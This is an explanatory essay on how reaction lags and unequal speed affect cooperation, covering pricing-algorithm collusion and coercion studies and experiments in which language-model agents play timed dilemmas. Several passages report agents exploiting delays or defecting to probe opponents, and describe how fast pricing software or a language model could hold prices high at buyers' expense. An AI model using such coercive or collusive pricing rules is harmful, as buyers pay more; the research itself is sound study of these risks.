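Software agents can often get better evidence than the players in these models. In the timeout example, suppose the service logs its restarts, so that agents can ignore most timeouts that flooding didn't cause. If false alarms fall from one every 10 seconds to one every 100 seconds and flooding remains as easy to detect, the loss drops from 0.22 to 0.02 per second.

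A log that lists requests by agent would help more, because it would show which agent flooded the service. The firms in Sannikov and Skrzypacz's model can't sustain collusion because they lack this kind of information. The operator could take capacity from the agent that flooded and give it to the other, much as the lysine cartel did, so the penalty wouldn't waste capacity. The service would have to keep the log, since an agent could leave out its own floods.

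Receipts for good conduct are weak evidence if they arrive at random, for the same reason that the "running smoothly" messages are. They become useful if they arrive on a fixed schedule. If the service issues a receipt every second to each agent that stayed within its limit throughout that second, a missing receipt is sudden bad news. The service would also need to number the receipts so that agents without a common clock could match late ones to the right thread.

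Shared state can solve the problem of the score near 50. If agents each sample a fluctuating load figure, they may get readings on opposite sides of a cutoff. If the service instead publishes one numbered reading, or a single alert when the load passes the cutoff, they can all act on the same information.

Whether to publish a log live or in batches depends on its accuracy. If the log is exact, delay only gives a flooding agent more time before the others respond. If it is noisy, batches could help agents that already share a sound rule for judging a whole batch, but the Minnesota students did better with live information and a chance to state their plans. An operator that must base sanctions on old figures can reduce the risk of swings by tightening limits gradually instead of switching abruptly from tolerance to punishment.

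## When one agent is faster than the other

Agents that share a service or a market seldom react equally fast. An agent that defects keeps its gain until the other responds, so its temptation to defect depends on the other agent's lag. The faster agent is therefore more tempted to defect, because the slower agent's threat to retaliate is weaker.

### Lags of 1 second and 40 seconds

Suppose that A responds to flooding after 1 second and B after 40. The game can end at any moment and lasts 60 seconds on average, and both agents use grim trigger. The threshold for equal lags then splits into two conditions:

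- A holds back if exp(−rτ_B) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).
- B holds back if exp(−rτ_A) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Cooperation needs both agents, so it depends on the longer lag. With T = 18, R = 10 and P = 4, the longest lag that allows cooperation is about 34 seconds, and B's lag is longer.

| | A floods first | B floods first |
|---|---|---|
| Expected time before the other responds | 29.2 s | 1.0 s |
| Gain during that time | 234 answers | 8 answers |
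| Expected loss afterwards | 185 answers | 354 answers |
| Net result | +49 | −346 |

Two agents would cooperate if each took 20.5 seconds, the average of these lags. Cutting B's lag to 33 seconds would also restore cooperation, but making A even faster would not. If T were 14 instead of 18, the limit would be 55 seconds and the agents would cooperate despite their different lags.

A known end time undermines cooperation more when the agents have unequal lags, even with T at 14. In a game of exactly 60 seconds, A does best to flood at second 20, because B's response then takes effect only as the game ends. If B foresees this, it does best to flood at second 19, since A takes a second to respond. Against that plan, A does best to flood from the start. Cooperation therefore unravels in two steps, compared with about a hundred for two agents with lags of 0.6 seconds.

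If A cooperates to the end, it forgoes 160 answers on top of 600, while B forgoes only 4. The argument that agents may ignore very small gains can apply to B but hardly to A.

### Speed as a threat

The same speed lets A discipline a rival that never thinks ahead. Suppose B must keep each action for L seconds and considers only its payoff until its next choice. In simultaneous rounds, such a player always floods. If A copies B's action after τ seconds, however, B gets Tτ + P(L − τ) by flooding and RL by holding back. B therefore holds back if

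τ/L ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 14 and 4, A has to respond within 60 per cent of B's period to make flooding worse for B than holding back. If B chooses every 40 seconds and A responds in 1 second, B gets 170 answers per period by flooding and 400 by holding back.

B cannot restrain A in the same way, because A could flood for most of a period before B responded. Something else has to restrain A, such as a rule in its software that its owner rarely changes. But a fixed rule can be unfair. Suppose A's program floods after 1 second if B floods, but if B holds back, it holds back for the first 18 seconds of each period and then floods for 22. B still does better by holding back, getting 180 answers instead of 170. A gets 488, more than the 400 it would get from full cooperation.

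Economists have studied this combination of speed and commitment in shops' pricing software. For two sellers, cooperating means keeping prices high, and defecting means undercutting.

### Shops that reprice hourly, daily and weekly

Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine at five large American online retailers from April 2018 to October 2019. Two of the retailers changed prices at any hour of the week, one changed them once a day in the early morning, and two changed them once a week, just after midnight on Sunday.

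The fast retailers appeared to watch the slow ones. When one of the weekly retailers changed a price, the two fastest changed the price of the same product 13 and 34 per cent more often than usual over the next 72 hours. Faster retailers also charged less for identical products. The other hourly retailer charged 6.6 per cent more than the fastest one, the daily retailer about 10 per cent more, and the weekly retailers 28 and 33 per cent more.

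Brown and MacKay explain these differences with a model in which nobody colludes. In their example, two sellers have no costs, and each sells 1 − p + q units, where p is its own price and q is the other's. A seller earns the most by charging (1 + q)/2, so each wants to charge more when the other does. If they set prices simultaneously, both charge 1 and each earns 1.

Suppose seller 1 sets its price once a week while seller 2 can reprice at any moment. Seller 1 knows that seller 2 will respond to any price p by charging (1 + p)/2. Seller 1's sales are therefore 1 − p + (1 + p)/2, and its profit is p(1.5 − 0.5p), which is highest at p = 1.5. Seller 2 then charges 1.25. Seller 1 would gain by cutting its price to 1.125 if seller 2's price stayed at 1.25, but seller 2 would cut its price too.

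| Seller 2's speed | Prices (1, 2) | Profits (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as seller 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Can reply halfway through each period | 1.2, 1.1 | 1.08, 1.21 |
| Can reply at once | 1.5, 1.25 | 1.125, 1.56 |

Speed works as a commitment because seller 2 can credibly promise to undercut any price, which makes it pointless for seller 1 to compete hard for customers. The fast seller gains more, but the slow seller gains too and has no reason to catch up. In the middle case, seller 1 would lose 0.08 by matching seller 2's speed, because both would return to a price of 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, being slow only exposes an agent to exploitation.

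If both sellers are fast, they can still keep prices high by committing to rules that depend on each other's prices. Suppose each charges 1 plus a third of the other's price. Both then charge 1.5, the price that maximises their joint profit in this example. If one seller cut its price, the other's would fall by a third as much, which is just enough to make the cut unprofitable. The rule needs no memory of past prices and contains no threat that a regulator would easily recognise.

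Brown and MacKay estimated the effect on the medicine market by fitting a version of the model to the five retailers and comparing it with simultaneous pricing. Unequal speed raised average prices by 5 per cent and profits by 10 per cent, and lowered consumer surplus (the value buyers get beyond what they pay) by 4 per cent. These figures come from a simulation, and the retailers may have differed in ways other than speed, such as customer loyalty. Brown and MacKay did find that shipping and distribution costs explained little of the price gap.

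### One fast seller and a short-sighted rival

In that model, the fast seller always chooses its most profitable reply to the current price. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Collusion and Coercion with Naive Rivals*, ask what the fast seller could achieve by planning further ahead. Ordinary collusion requires every seller to value the future, remember past prices and understand that it has a strategic rival. Brown and MacKay call a seller naive if it doesn't meet all three requirements.

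A fast seller can keep even a naive rival's price high, because it can punish a price cut before the rival's next chance to reprice. In one example, the rival keeps to the price that maximises joint profit if the fast seller can respond within half the rival's pricing period. If the rival reprices every Sunday, the fast seller has three and a half days to respond.

If the fast seller instantly matches every price the rival sets, the rival can never take customers from it by cutting its own price. A cut raises the rival's sales a little, but only because both sellers now charge less. The rival therefore earns the most at the price that maximizes the two sellers' joint profit. It can find that price by trying different ones and comparing its profits, without understanding the fast seller's strategy.

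This explains the slow seller's behaviour but not the fast seller's, since the fast seller could earn more today by undercutting a rival that charges a high price. In Brown and MacKay's *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (2025), the fast seller doesn't undercut because its price is set by an algorithm that it seldom reprograms. The table gives their results for another pair of identical sellers without costs.

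| | Prices (fast, slow) | Profits (fast, slow) |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous pricing | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Lasting commitment only | 1.14, 1.05 | 0.76, 0.82 |
| Speed only | 1.05, 1.14 | 0.82, 0.76 |
| Speed and lasting commitment | 1.93, 2.15 | 1.21, 0.76 |
| Full collusion | 2.00, 2.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |

Together, the two have a far larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The algorithm charges 1.93 as long as the slow seller charges 2.15, and responds to any other price immediately with its own most profitable price. The slow seller's best alternative is to charge 1.14, which would also earn it 0.76, so it gains nothing by leaving 2.15. Like the unfair rule on the shared service, the algorithm gives the slow seller just enough profit to go along. Buyers do worse than they would under full collusion.

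This works exactly only if the slow seller understands the algorithm. Brown and MacKay also consider a slow seller that ignores the other seller and nudges its price in whichever direction increases its profit. When two sellers that both do this price simultaneously, they end up at the competitive price of 1. Against a fast seller that instantly moves its own price in proportion, the slow seller settles at 1.73. If the fast seller responds halfway through each period instead, the slow seller settles at 1.33.

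These results assume that one seller has a lasting advantage in speed and sticks to its rule. Both assumptions have some support. One provider of pricing software promises to react to competitors' changes within 90 seconds, and others invite sellers to "set it and forget it". But MacKay said in WTOP's *What’s ‘algorithmic coercion,’ and why is it making things we buy more expensive?* (2026) that the research had not explored which companies use their speed to coerce rivals.

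There is also empirical evidence from petrol stations. Brown and MacKay cite a study by Byrne and colleagues, which found that unequal pricing speeds raised prices in a market where a legal settlement had stopped one retailer from quickly observing and responding to its rivals' prices. In Germany, Assad and colleagues found higher prices after stations adopted pricing algorithms, but where two stations competed, prices rose only after both had adopted them. That pattern fits collusion, or both sellers using pricing rules, better than coercion by one fast seller.

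### Algorithms that learn to set prices

In the models so far, somebody designs the pricing rule, but algorithms can also learn their own by trial and error. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning algorithms set prices simultaneously in repeated rounds. The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one undercut the other, a limited period of punishment followed, and then both gradually returned to high prices.

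Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, objects that competing programs are unlikely to update their prices at exactly the same time, and has them take turns instead. This also makes the learning problem smaller, because the rival's last price is still in force when an algorithm responds to it. With simultaneous updates, the algorithm would have to store past prices to punish a price cut.

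When the algorithms had only a few prices to choose from, they often settled on a high price and punished departures from it. With more prices, they increasingly fell into cycles in which they undercut each other step by step until one raised its price sharply and the decline began again. Average prices in these cycles were still above the competitive level. The cycles were generally not equilibria, so at least one seller could have done better by changing its strategy.

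*Collusion and Artificial Intelligence* (Ballestero, 2022) added randomly changing costs to a similar turn-taking market. Greater uncertainty made collusion harder and led to price wars. An algorithm in such a market has trouble telling whether a rival is responding to higher costs or trying to undercut it.

"Asynchronous" can describe how an algorithm learns, as it does in work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes. An asynchronous learner updates its estimate only for the price it charged, while a synchronous learner also works out what other prices would have earned. Both kinds may set prices at the same moment as their rivals, so a finding about asynchronous learning is not necessarily about agents that move at different times.

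### Algorithms compared with people

High prices among algorithms matter more if people in the same market would have competed harder. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Werner (2025) compared algorithms with people in a market where sellers set prices simultaneously. In each round, 60 simulated buyers each bought one unit from the cheapest seller if the price was no more than 4. Sellers had no costs and chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. The competitive benchmark was 1, and the price that maximized the sellers' joint profit was 4. After each round, the game had a 95 per cent chance of continuing.

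Werner recruited 313 participants, who each played three games, and simulated 1,000 markets with only algorithms. In mixed markets, people faced a trained algorithm with a fixed strategy. The table gives average market prices over all three games.

| Sellers run by algorithms | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| One | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| Two | 3.97 | 2.48 |
| Three | – | 2.26 |

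Two algorithms came close to the joint-profit price. Human pairs improved with practice, from 2.14 in the first game to 2.84 in the third, but stayed well below the algorithms. A person paired with an algorithm did about as well as two people. In markets with three sellers, experienced people caught up with the algorithms, and putting one algorithm with two people seemed to make the market more competitive.

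The best algorithms in two-seller markets all learned the same version of win-stay, lose-shift. It charges 4 if both sellers last charged 4 or both last charged 1, and otherwise charges 1. As on the shared service, this rule restores cooperation after a single lapse if both sides move at the same time, but not if they take turns. An algorithm trained on simultaneous moves may therefore stop colluding when the timing changes. Klein's results suggest that algorithms trained to take turns can find other ways to keep prices high.

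### From the laboratory to the market

Critics doubt that such experiments predict what firms' software will do. According to *Artificial Collusion*, Q-learning's collusive equilibria depend on competitors being committed to the same algorithm and emerge only on timescales that are irrelevant to a firm's objective. Werner, for example, counted an algorithm as finished only when its preferred choices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds, which would take more than 11 years at one price change an hour.

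Werner replies that firms would train an algorithm in a simulated market before using it, as developers did with programs that play Go and chess. This is a good answer to the objection about time but only a partial answer to the objection about rivals, because the algorithm must then face rivals it did not train with. Werner acknowledges that Q-learning can fit too closely to its training partner, and chose an algorithm for the mixed markets partly for its performance after unexpected moves. Even so, the average price was 2.61 when that algorithm faced a person, compared with 3.97 when two algorithms had trained together.

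Sellers may also be unable to agree on one of many possible high prices without talking. Klein reports that Kühn, Tadelis and Schwalbe consider such agreement unrealistic, largely because people in experiments find it difficult. Known cartels that used algorithms also involved illegal human conduct. Klein answers that the simulated algorithms do coordinate without messages, and that the lack of known cases does not rule it out. The simulations show that coordination is possible, but two copies of one learning method have an easier task than programs from competing suppliers.

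High prices can also arise because algorithms haven't yet learned to undercut each other, in which case better software would lower them. Klein suspects this happened in an earlier study, where prices stayed high even though the algorithms had no memory and so could not punish a price cut. To test for this, Werner checked whether a seller would have profited from cutting its price. The cut would have been unprofitable in 81 per cent of the two-seller simulations and 63 per cent of the three-seller ones, so effective punishment sustained most of the high prices.

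These objections apply much less to a fast seller with a fixed rule, which needs no long training and no agreement. They also apply differently to language models, which can be instructed to match every price cut, or can work out the advantage of doing so from the rules of the market, without 100,000 rounds of practice. A model would still need to respond quickly enough and keep to its rule when undercutting looked profitable.

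### Who pays when sellers cooperate

Cooperation between agents can benefit their owners and harm everyone they deal with. Two agents can stop flooding a service without harming anyone else, but when two sellers stop undercutting each other, buyers pay more. In Brown and MacKay's first example, the sellers together always sell 2 units. Buyers pay a total of 2 under simultaneous pricing and about 2.69, or 34 per cent more, when one seller can reply at once.

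Antitrust law focuses on collusion, and MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue that it cannot solve this problem because the harm arises even when firms do not collude. They propose regulating when and how firms set prices. In the example, prices return to 1 if both sellers reprice at the same frequency and neither uses a rule based on the other's price.

Equal speed alone does not protect buyers, however, because short reaction lags also make ordinary collusion easier for two far-sighted sellers that see each other's prices clearly. Slowing down the fast seller is therefore safer for buyers than speeding up the slow one, although slower repricing also makes it harder for sellers to adjust to changes in demand. An online marketplace could limit how fast its sellers reprice, but it may not want to. Brown and MacKay find that a platform that prioritizes sellers' profits would rather let some sellers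 use faster algorithms and keep to fixed rules, because this weakens competition without any coordination between sellers.

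## How language-model agents respond to delay

Unlike a pricing algorithm, which follows a rule that somebody wrote or that it learned over many thousands of rounds, a language model may have to work out how to respond to an unfamiliar delay from the prompt and the moves it sees. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata tested this with a prisoner's dilemma played over time. Two agents, running on GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4, played for 60 seconds in one-second steps. Both had the same communication delay, which ranged from 0 to 20 seconds. Each agent had an assigned personality, and its instructions did not tell it to exploit the delay. The researchers ran ten games per condition and scored the last 20 seconds of each.

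The researchers chose to study delay because they think work on cooperation among AI agents has concentrated on rules and institutions. They argue that the lower layers of their five-layer framework, especially computing and communication resources, have received too little attention.

### Cooperation falls, then recovers

Mutual cooperation fell as the delay grew from little or none, then recovered when the delay became very long. Exploitation, in which one agent defects while the other cooperates, rose and then fell. Mutual defection hardly changed.

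At any moment both agents are cooperating, both are defecting, or one is exploiting the other, so the three shares of time add up to one. Because mutual defection stayed constant, the fall in cooperation had to produce an equal rise in exploitation, so the rise is not separate evidence. The constant level of mutual defection is the informative result, because under grim trigger a breakdown would have ended in both agents defecting.

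How much a pair loses from delay depends on whether one agent exploits the other or both defect. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1. The calculations here assume S = 0, its value in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, where the other three payoffs are the same. A pair then earns 6 points a second when both cooperate, 5 when one exploits the other and 2 when both defect. Two agents that take turns exploiting each other therefore earn a sixth less than they would by cooperating, although an agent that is always exploited earns nothing.

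### Retaliation that arrives late

After checking their explanation with a simple model, Nishimoto and colleagues concluded that two effects of delay interact to produce the U shape. A defector keeps its gain for longer when the other agent responds late, so defection becomes more attractive. But each retaliation also takes longer to provoke the next, so there are fewer cycles of retaliation when the delay is very long.

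A separate calculation shows when the second effect can work. Suppose A defects for four seconds, starting at second 10, and each agent otherwise copies what the other did one delay earlier. With a 5-second delay, B defects from second 15 to 19, A from 20 to 24, and so on. One agent therefore exploits the other for 16 of the last 20 seconds. A 10-second delay reduces this to 8 seconds, and a 20-second delay reduces it to 4. If longer delays also make an opening defection more likely, until nearly every game contains one, cooperation first falls and then recovers as the delay grows.

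The recovery disappears if A keeps defecting until B's reply takes effect. With a 20-second delay, A defects from second 10 to 30, B from 30 to 50, and A again until the end. After the first defection, one agent is always exploiting the other, however long the delay. So late retaliation helps only if agents stop defecting before they are punished.

Language models can fall into such chains without any added delay. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) describes a 30-round dilemma between two models that could not exchange messages. They cooperated until round 6, when one defected to "probe the opponent's strategy". Each then copied the other's previous action, so one returned to cooperation just as the other retaliated. By round 20 each had decided that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end. In a corresponding game with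 messages, both models defected in rounds 16 and 17, told each other that they wanted to cooperate, and resumed cooperating in round 18.

These are single games chosen as illustrations, but they suggest another reason for the recovery. The silent pair took about 14 rounds of feuding to give up on cooperating. In a 60-second game, an opening defection can set off 11 further replies when the delay is 5 seconds, but only two when it is 20 seconds. With the longer delay, the game may end before the agents have feuded long enough to give up.

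That would also fit the flat rate of mutual defection, and it would make the position of the U depend on the length of the game. Agents with a 20-second delay that played for four minutes should then behave like agents with a 5-second delay that played for one minute. If the agents with the longer delay still cooperated more, the delay itself would be causing the extra cooperation.

### The data against the reaction-lag formula

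With these payoffs, Friedman and Oprea's formula for a game with a known end predicts that the median pair will cooperate for a fraction 1 − 3.54τ of the game, where τ is the reaction lag divided by the game's length. The predictions in the table take the stated delay as the whole lag, or one step (one second) when there is no added delay. The last column converts the prediction to the last 20 seconds, the only period the experiment scored.

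| Delay | Predicted cooperation, whole minute | Median end of cooperation | Predicted cooperation, last 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (lag of 1 s) | 94% | second 56 | 82% |
| 5 s | 71% | second 42 | 12% |
| 10 s | 41% | second 25 | 0% |
| 15 s | 12% | second 7 | 0% |
| 20 s | 0% | second 0 | 0% |

The convention for counting delay strongly affects the prediction. If the stated delay applies both when an action is sent to the central server and when the server relays it, an agent that defects benefits for twice the stated delay before any response takes effect. The prediction for the whole minute then drops to 41 per cent at a delay of 5 seconds and to zero at 10 seconds.

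Under either convention, the formula correctly predicts that cooperation falls as the delay rises from zero. But it assumes that both agents defect once cooperation ends, which doesn't match the data. It fails completely at long delays, where it predicts no cooperation.

Changing the formula's details would not make the recovery an equilibrium. With these payoffs, defecting against a grim-trigger partner scores more than cooperating whenever the time left is less than twice the delay. If the delay is 10 seconds or more, this holds throughout the scored period. An agent with a 20-second delay can defect from second 40 onwards without any reply taking effect before the end, and score 40 points more than the 180 it would get by cooperating for the full minute.

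A tolerance for small losses cannot explain it either. At a lag of 20 seconds, an agent that plans to cooperate to the end may give up 60 points, a third of the cooperative total, compared with its best reply. The students in Santa Cruz risked less than 1 per cent with the easiest payoffs. When those students had only four steps in a minute, a lag of 15 seconds, they never established cooperation.

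A different benchmark applies if the agents don't know when the game will stop. If they expect it to last another minute on average, grim trigger can sustain cooperation at any lag below about 42 seconds. Every delay in the experiment meets that condition, even if the delay counts twice. Cooperation at 20 seconds would then be consistent with equilibrium. The U shape would still need another explanation, because a longer lag never makes the condition for cooperation easier to meet.

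### Ten games and agreeable agents

Ten games per condition is a small sample for establishing a U-shaped curve. If the share of time spent cooperating varied between games with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, two conditions would have to differ by about 27 points before the gap exceeded two standard errors. The many seconds within each game add little information, because an agent's choice in one second depends heavily on what happened just before. Both the decline and the recovery would have to exceed two standard errors for the U shape to be well supported.

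The agents' personality may matter even more. They all had the same agreeable profile and tended to return to cooperation after a conflict. The calculation with copying agents showed that the recovery depends on this behaviour.

Long delays also leave the agents with little to react to. If news takes 20 seconds, an agent plays the first third of the game without learning anything about its partner, and in the scored period it sees only what happened between seconds 20 and 40. Much of what it does therefore depends on its disposition. Agreeable agents would start by cooperating, receive old news of cooperation and carry on. Suspicious agents might start by defecting and receive old news of defection, and mutual defection would then increase instead. Nishimoto and colleagues warn that agents with selfish objectives or personality traits might exploit delays spontaneously, but results from one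 personality profile can't show how much the curve depends on personality.

Opportunism is also hard to distinguish from confusion. Nishimoto and colleagues report that agents began to exploit slow responses as the delay grew. Some of the one-sided defection must have been deliberate, but two agents that only retaliate will also produce it when their information is old, as the silent pair did in rounds 6 to 20. The timing and frequency of first defections are a better measure of temptation, because no earlier defection can have provoked them. If delay makes defection more attractive, first defections should become more common as the delay rises and stay common at 20 seconds, even though cooperation recovers.

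Because both agents had the same delay, the experiment doesn't test what happens when a fast agent faces a slow one. Theory suggests that the U-shaped pattern might not hold in that case. The fast agent could see the slow one's retaliation at once and cooperate just long enough to stop it, which would let it exploit the delay without setting off a long cycle of retaliation. The experiment also used 2025 models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and a stronger model may be more likely to notice that it can't be punished for anything it does in the last 20 seconds.

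### Whether thinking uses up time

A simulated second need not correspond to a second of computation. If the game pauses while both models choose, an agent that deliberates for half a minute reacts as fast as one that answers immediately, and the only lag is what the experimenters added. The game then resembles a dilemma with 60 simultaneous rounds in which each agent learns of the other's moves late. This design isolates the effect of communication delay, but it doesn't make agents choose between answering quickly and thinking longer.

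*GPTNT* (2026) shows how an experiment can include that choice. Two models play the video game *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, in which a Defuser works on a bomb while an Expert gives advice. In the default mode, the bomb's clock keeps running while the models generate text, and neither model waits for the other, so every token uses game time, whether in a message or in private reasoning. In the synchronous mode, the game pauses during generation and limits the number of steps instead. Running a dilemma in both modes would separate the effects of delayed information from those of slow reasoning.

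Some designs compromise between the two. In Sehgal and colleagues' timed negotiations, the clock advanced one minute for every 150 words of a message, but not for the model's reasoning or for the structured offer attached to the message.

Their results also show that an agent's behaviour near a deadline can depend heavily on how the prompt presents the time. GPT-5.1 agents made offers of nearly the same value with or without a countdown, but they accepted 4.5 per cent of offers with one and 0.6 per cent without. Repeating the original time limit at every turn did not reliably help. Asking models to track the time themselves helped some and hurt others, and a verbal cue that time was short could work better than a number. Behaviour in a dilemma scored in its last 20 seconds is likely to be just as sensitive to the prompt. Agents with a visible countdown might defect at the end, while agents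 without one might cooperate because they have not noticed the end is near.

### Delay when nobody gains by defecting

Delay can reduce joint success even when agents have no reason to betray each other. Wang and colleagues measured this in the team level of their shooting game, where four agents collect coins together while turrets fire at them. They ran the model Qwen 3.5 27B on their own hardware, set the game to advance every 250 milliseconds, and added delays of up to three seconds. They ran each level 20 times per condition and scored it from 0 to 1. In the competitive level, the model played against simple rule-based bots.

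| Added delay | Typical total delay | Team score | Competitive score | Game steps with an action ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 s | 0.18 | 0.38 | 74% |
| 0.25 s | 0.5 s | 0.15 | 0.34 | 49% |
| 1 s | 1.2 s | 0.09 | 0.21 | 20% |
| 3 s | 3.2 s | 0.02 | 0.16 | 8% |

The team score fell with each increase in delay. The agents stood still between decisions, and by the time they acted, the coins, turrets and teammates were no longer where they had been. The lack of recovery is consistent with Nishimoto and colleagues' explanation, since a team task has no chains of retaliation for a long delay to interrupt. The support is weak, because the two experiments differ in almost everything else, including the range of delays.

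More deliberation made some of these agents perform worse when the game did not pause for their decisions. Wang and colleagues gave Gemini-3.1 Pro a framework with memory and several rounds of reasoning per action. This improved its play when the game paused, but raised its typical response time from 3.2 to 5.9 seconds. When the game advanced every 40 milliseconds, the agent did worse with the framework than without it. Putting one model in charge of all four players improved coordination when the game paused, but decisions took about one and a half times as long, and there was little or no benefit at the faster setting. The memory and reasoning framework did help Qwen-3.5 9B, a much faster model on local hardware, raising the team score at 250 milliseconds from 0 to 0.05.

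In a dilemma, slow deliberation would also lengthen the agent's reaction lag and so weaken its threat to retaliate. None of these team experiments measures that effect. They do show that late actions can lower joint payoffs, so a drop under delay is not enough to establish that agents have become less cooperative.

### Changing the order of moves instead of the delay

In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested agents without delay and varied whether they moved at the same time. They used the dining philosophers problem, a standard computer science example. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and an agent can eat only when it holds both forks beside it. If every agent picks up the fork on its left, none can eat, and the game is deadlocked. They also counted a game as a deadlock if it ran out of time before every agent had eaten enough. They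 ran each condition 20 or 30 times, without messages between the agents.

| Model | Deadlocks, simultaneous moves | Deadlocks, one agent at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Random moves | 13% | 0% |

Moving in turn helped most models, because each agent could see which forks its neighbours had just taken. This resembles Lagunoff and Matsui's result that patient players with common interests escape a bad convention when their moves don't coincide. Claude Opus 4.5 was the exception, because its agents often waited for one another to act and its games stalled until time ran out.

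The agents could also break the deadlock by staggering their own moves. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was prompted to wait a turn or two at random before reaching for a fork, the deadlock rate under simultaneous moves fell from 90 per cent to zero. A fixed rule about which fork to take first worked equally well, as did three rounds of discussion before each move, but a single round left the rate at 87 per cent. Agents can announce their intentions in one round, but they may need another to revise them after hearing everyone else's.

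A random pause works here because all the agents want to avoid the deadlock. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same pause would also delay retaliation, and a partner that noticed the pause could defect during it.

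## What round-based tests of AI agents measure and miss

Most tests of cooperation between language models leave out delays, differences in speed and the order of moves. In each round, every agent chooses, the software waits for the slowest, and then all see the result. The format goes back to the tournaments that political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, in which programs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat did best.

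### Four dilemmas and four ways to make cooperation pay

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several mechanisms that should allow selfish agents to cooperate. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each agent's instructions were to maximise its own points. The models played four games:

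- a prisoner's dilemma with T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0;
- a traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both get that number. Otherwise the lower bidder gets the lower number plus 2, and the higher bidder gets it minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other;
- a trust game, in which one player decides how much to invest while the other decides whether to share the returns;
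- a public-goods game, in which three players each keep a point or contribute it, and each contribution pays half a point to all three.

The first mechanism is repetition, in which agents play repeatedly with the same partner. Under reputation, agents change partners every round and see a record of the new partner's past behaviour. Under mediation, agents can let a third party choose for them, knowing how its choice depends on who else delegates. Under contract, agents agree to pay one another amounts that depend on what each does. The agents propose the mediators and contracts and vote on them.

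In theory, repetition, mediation and contracts can each sustain full cooperation in these games, and reputation can too if the records go back far enough. The table gives the models' average scores on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulated population in which higher-scoring models become more common.

| Mechanism | Models in equal numbers | After selection |
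|---|---|---|
| None, single round | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In a single round, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, almost always defected. They therefore cooperated under the other mechanisms in response to incentives, rather than from a general tendency to cooperate. The average for repetition combines very different results from individual games. Models achieved 77 per cent of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma and 89 per cent in the trust game, but only 36 per cent in the traveller's dilemma and 33 per cent in the public-goods game.

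Each pairing of models ran only three times, so results for particular pairings are noisy. The averages are more reliable because they cover over 50,000 decisions.

### Tests that vary the ending, the order or the stock

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, put models into tournaments with ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. After each of five phases, successful players gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them. The prompts included the probability that a match would end after each round. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The table shows how often two of the models cooperated.

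| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least one half. Gemini cooperated less when the chance was below that threshold, as the theory predicts. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating even when this was no longer in its interest and died out, while Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16. Each tournament ran only once and the models are now old, but this design can show whether a model takes the future into account.

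Other tests change the order in which agents act, or what carries over between rounds. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), agents draw on a shared resource, and in some versions a dominant agent acts after seeing what the others took. The dominant agent then largely determines whether the resource survives. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four agents share an energy reserve that refills under moderate use, so their withdrawals in one round affect how much is left for later rounds.

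### Which way the results are likely to err

| What the rounds fix | Likely error for agents acting in real time |
|---|---|
| A full round passes before any reply | Understates cooperation if actions are visible and reversible |
| All agents choose at once | No clear direction |
| All agents are equally fast | Overstates cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma; understates how far sellers can raise prices |
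| Thinking takes no time | Mostly overstates cooperation |
| Reports of actions are immediate and exact | Overstates cooperation |
| Agents can choose afresh each round | Overstates cooperation if some gains are permanent |
| The end is random, known or hidden | No clear direction |

A round in these tests represents a long reaction lag. *CoopEval* uses an 80 per cent chance of another round. Setting exp(−rτ) to 0.8 gives a lag of 22 per cent of the game's average length, or 13 seconds for agents that share a service for a minute on average. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* uses a 70 per cent chance, which gives a lag of 36 per cent. The lags in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments range from 11 to 139 per cent. The students in Santa Cruz reacted within about 1 per cent of the game.

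Grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if (T − R)/(T − P) is at most exp(−rτ). That limit is 0.8 at *CoopEval*'s pace and 0.99 when the lag is short enough that rτ is 0.01. If a dilemma's ratio falls between these limits, agents would fail to cooperate in the test but could cooperate in real time. The ratio in *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma is 0.5, well below both limits, so the test's long rounds matter less than they would if the temptation to defect were stronger.

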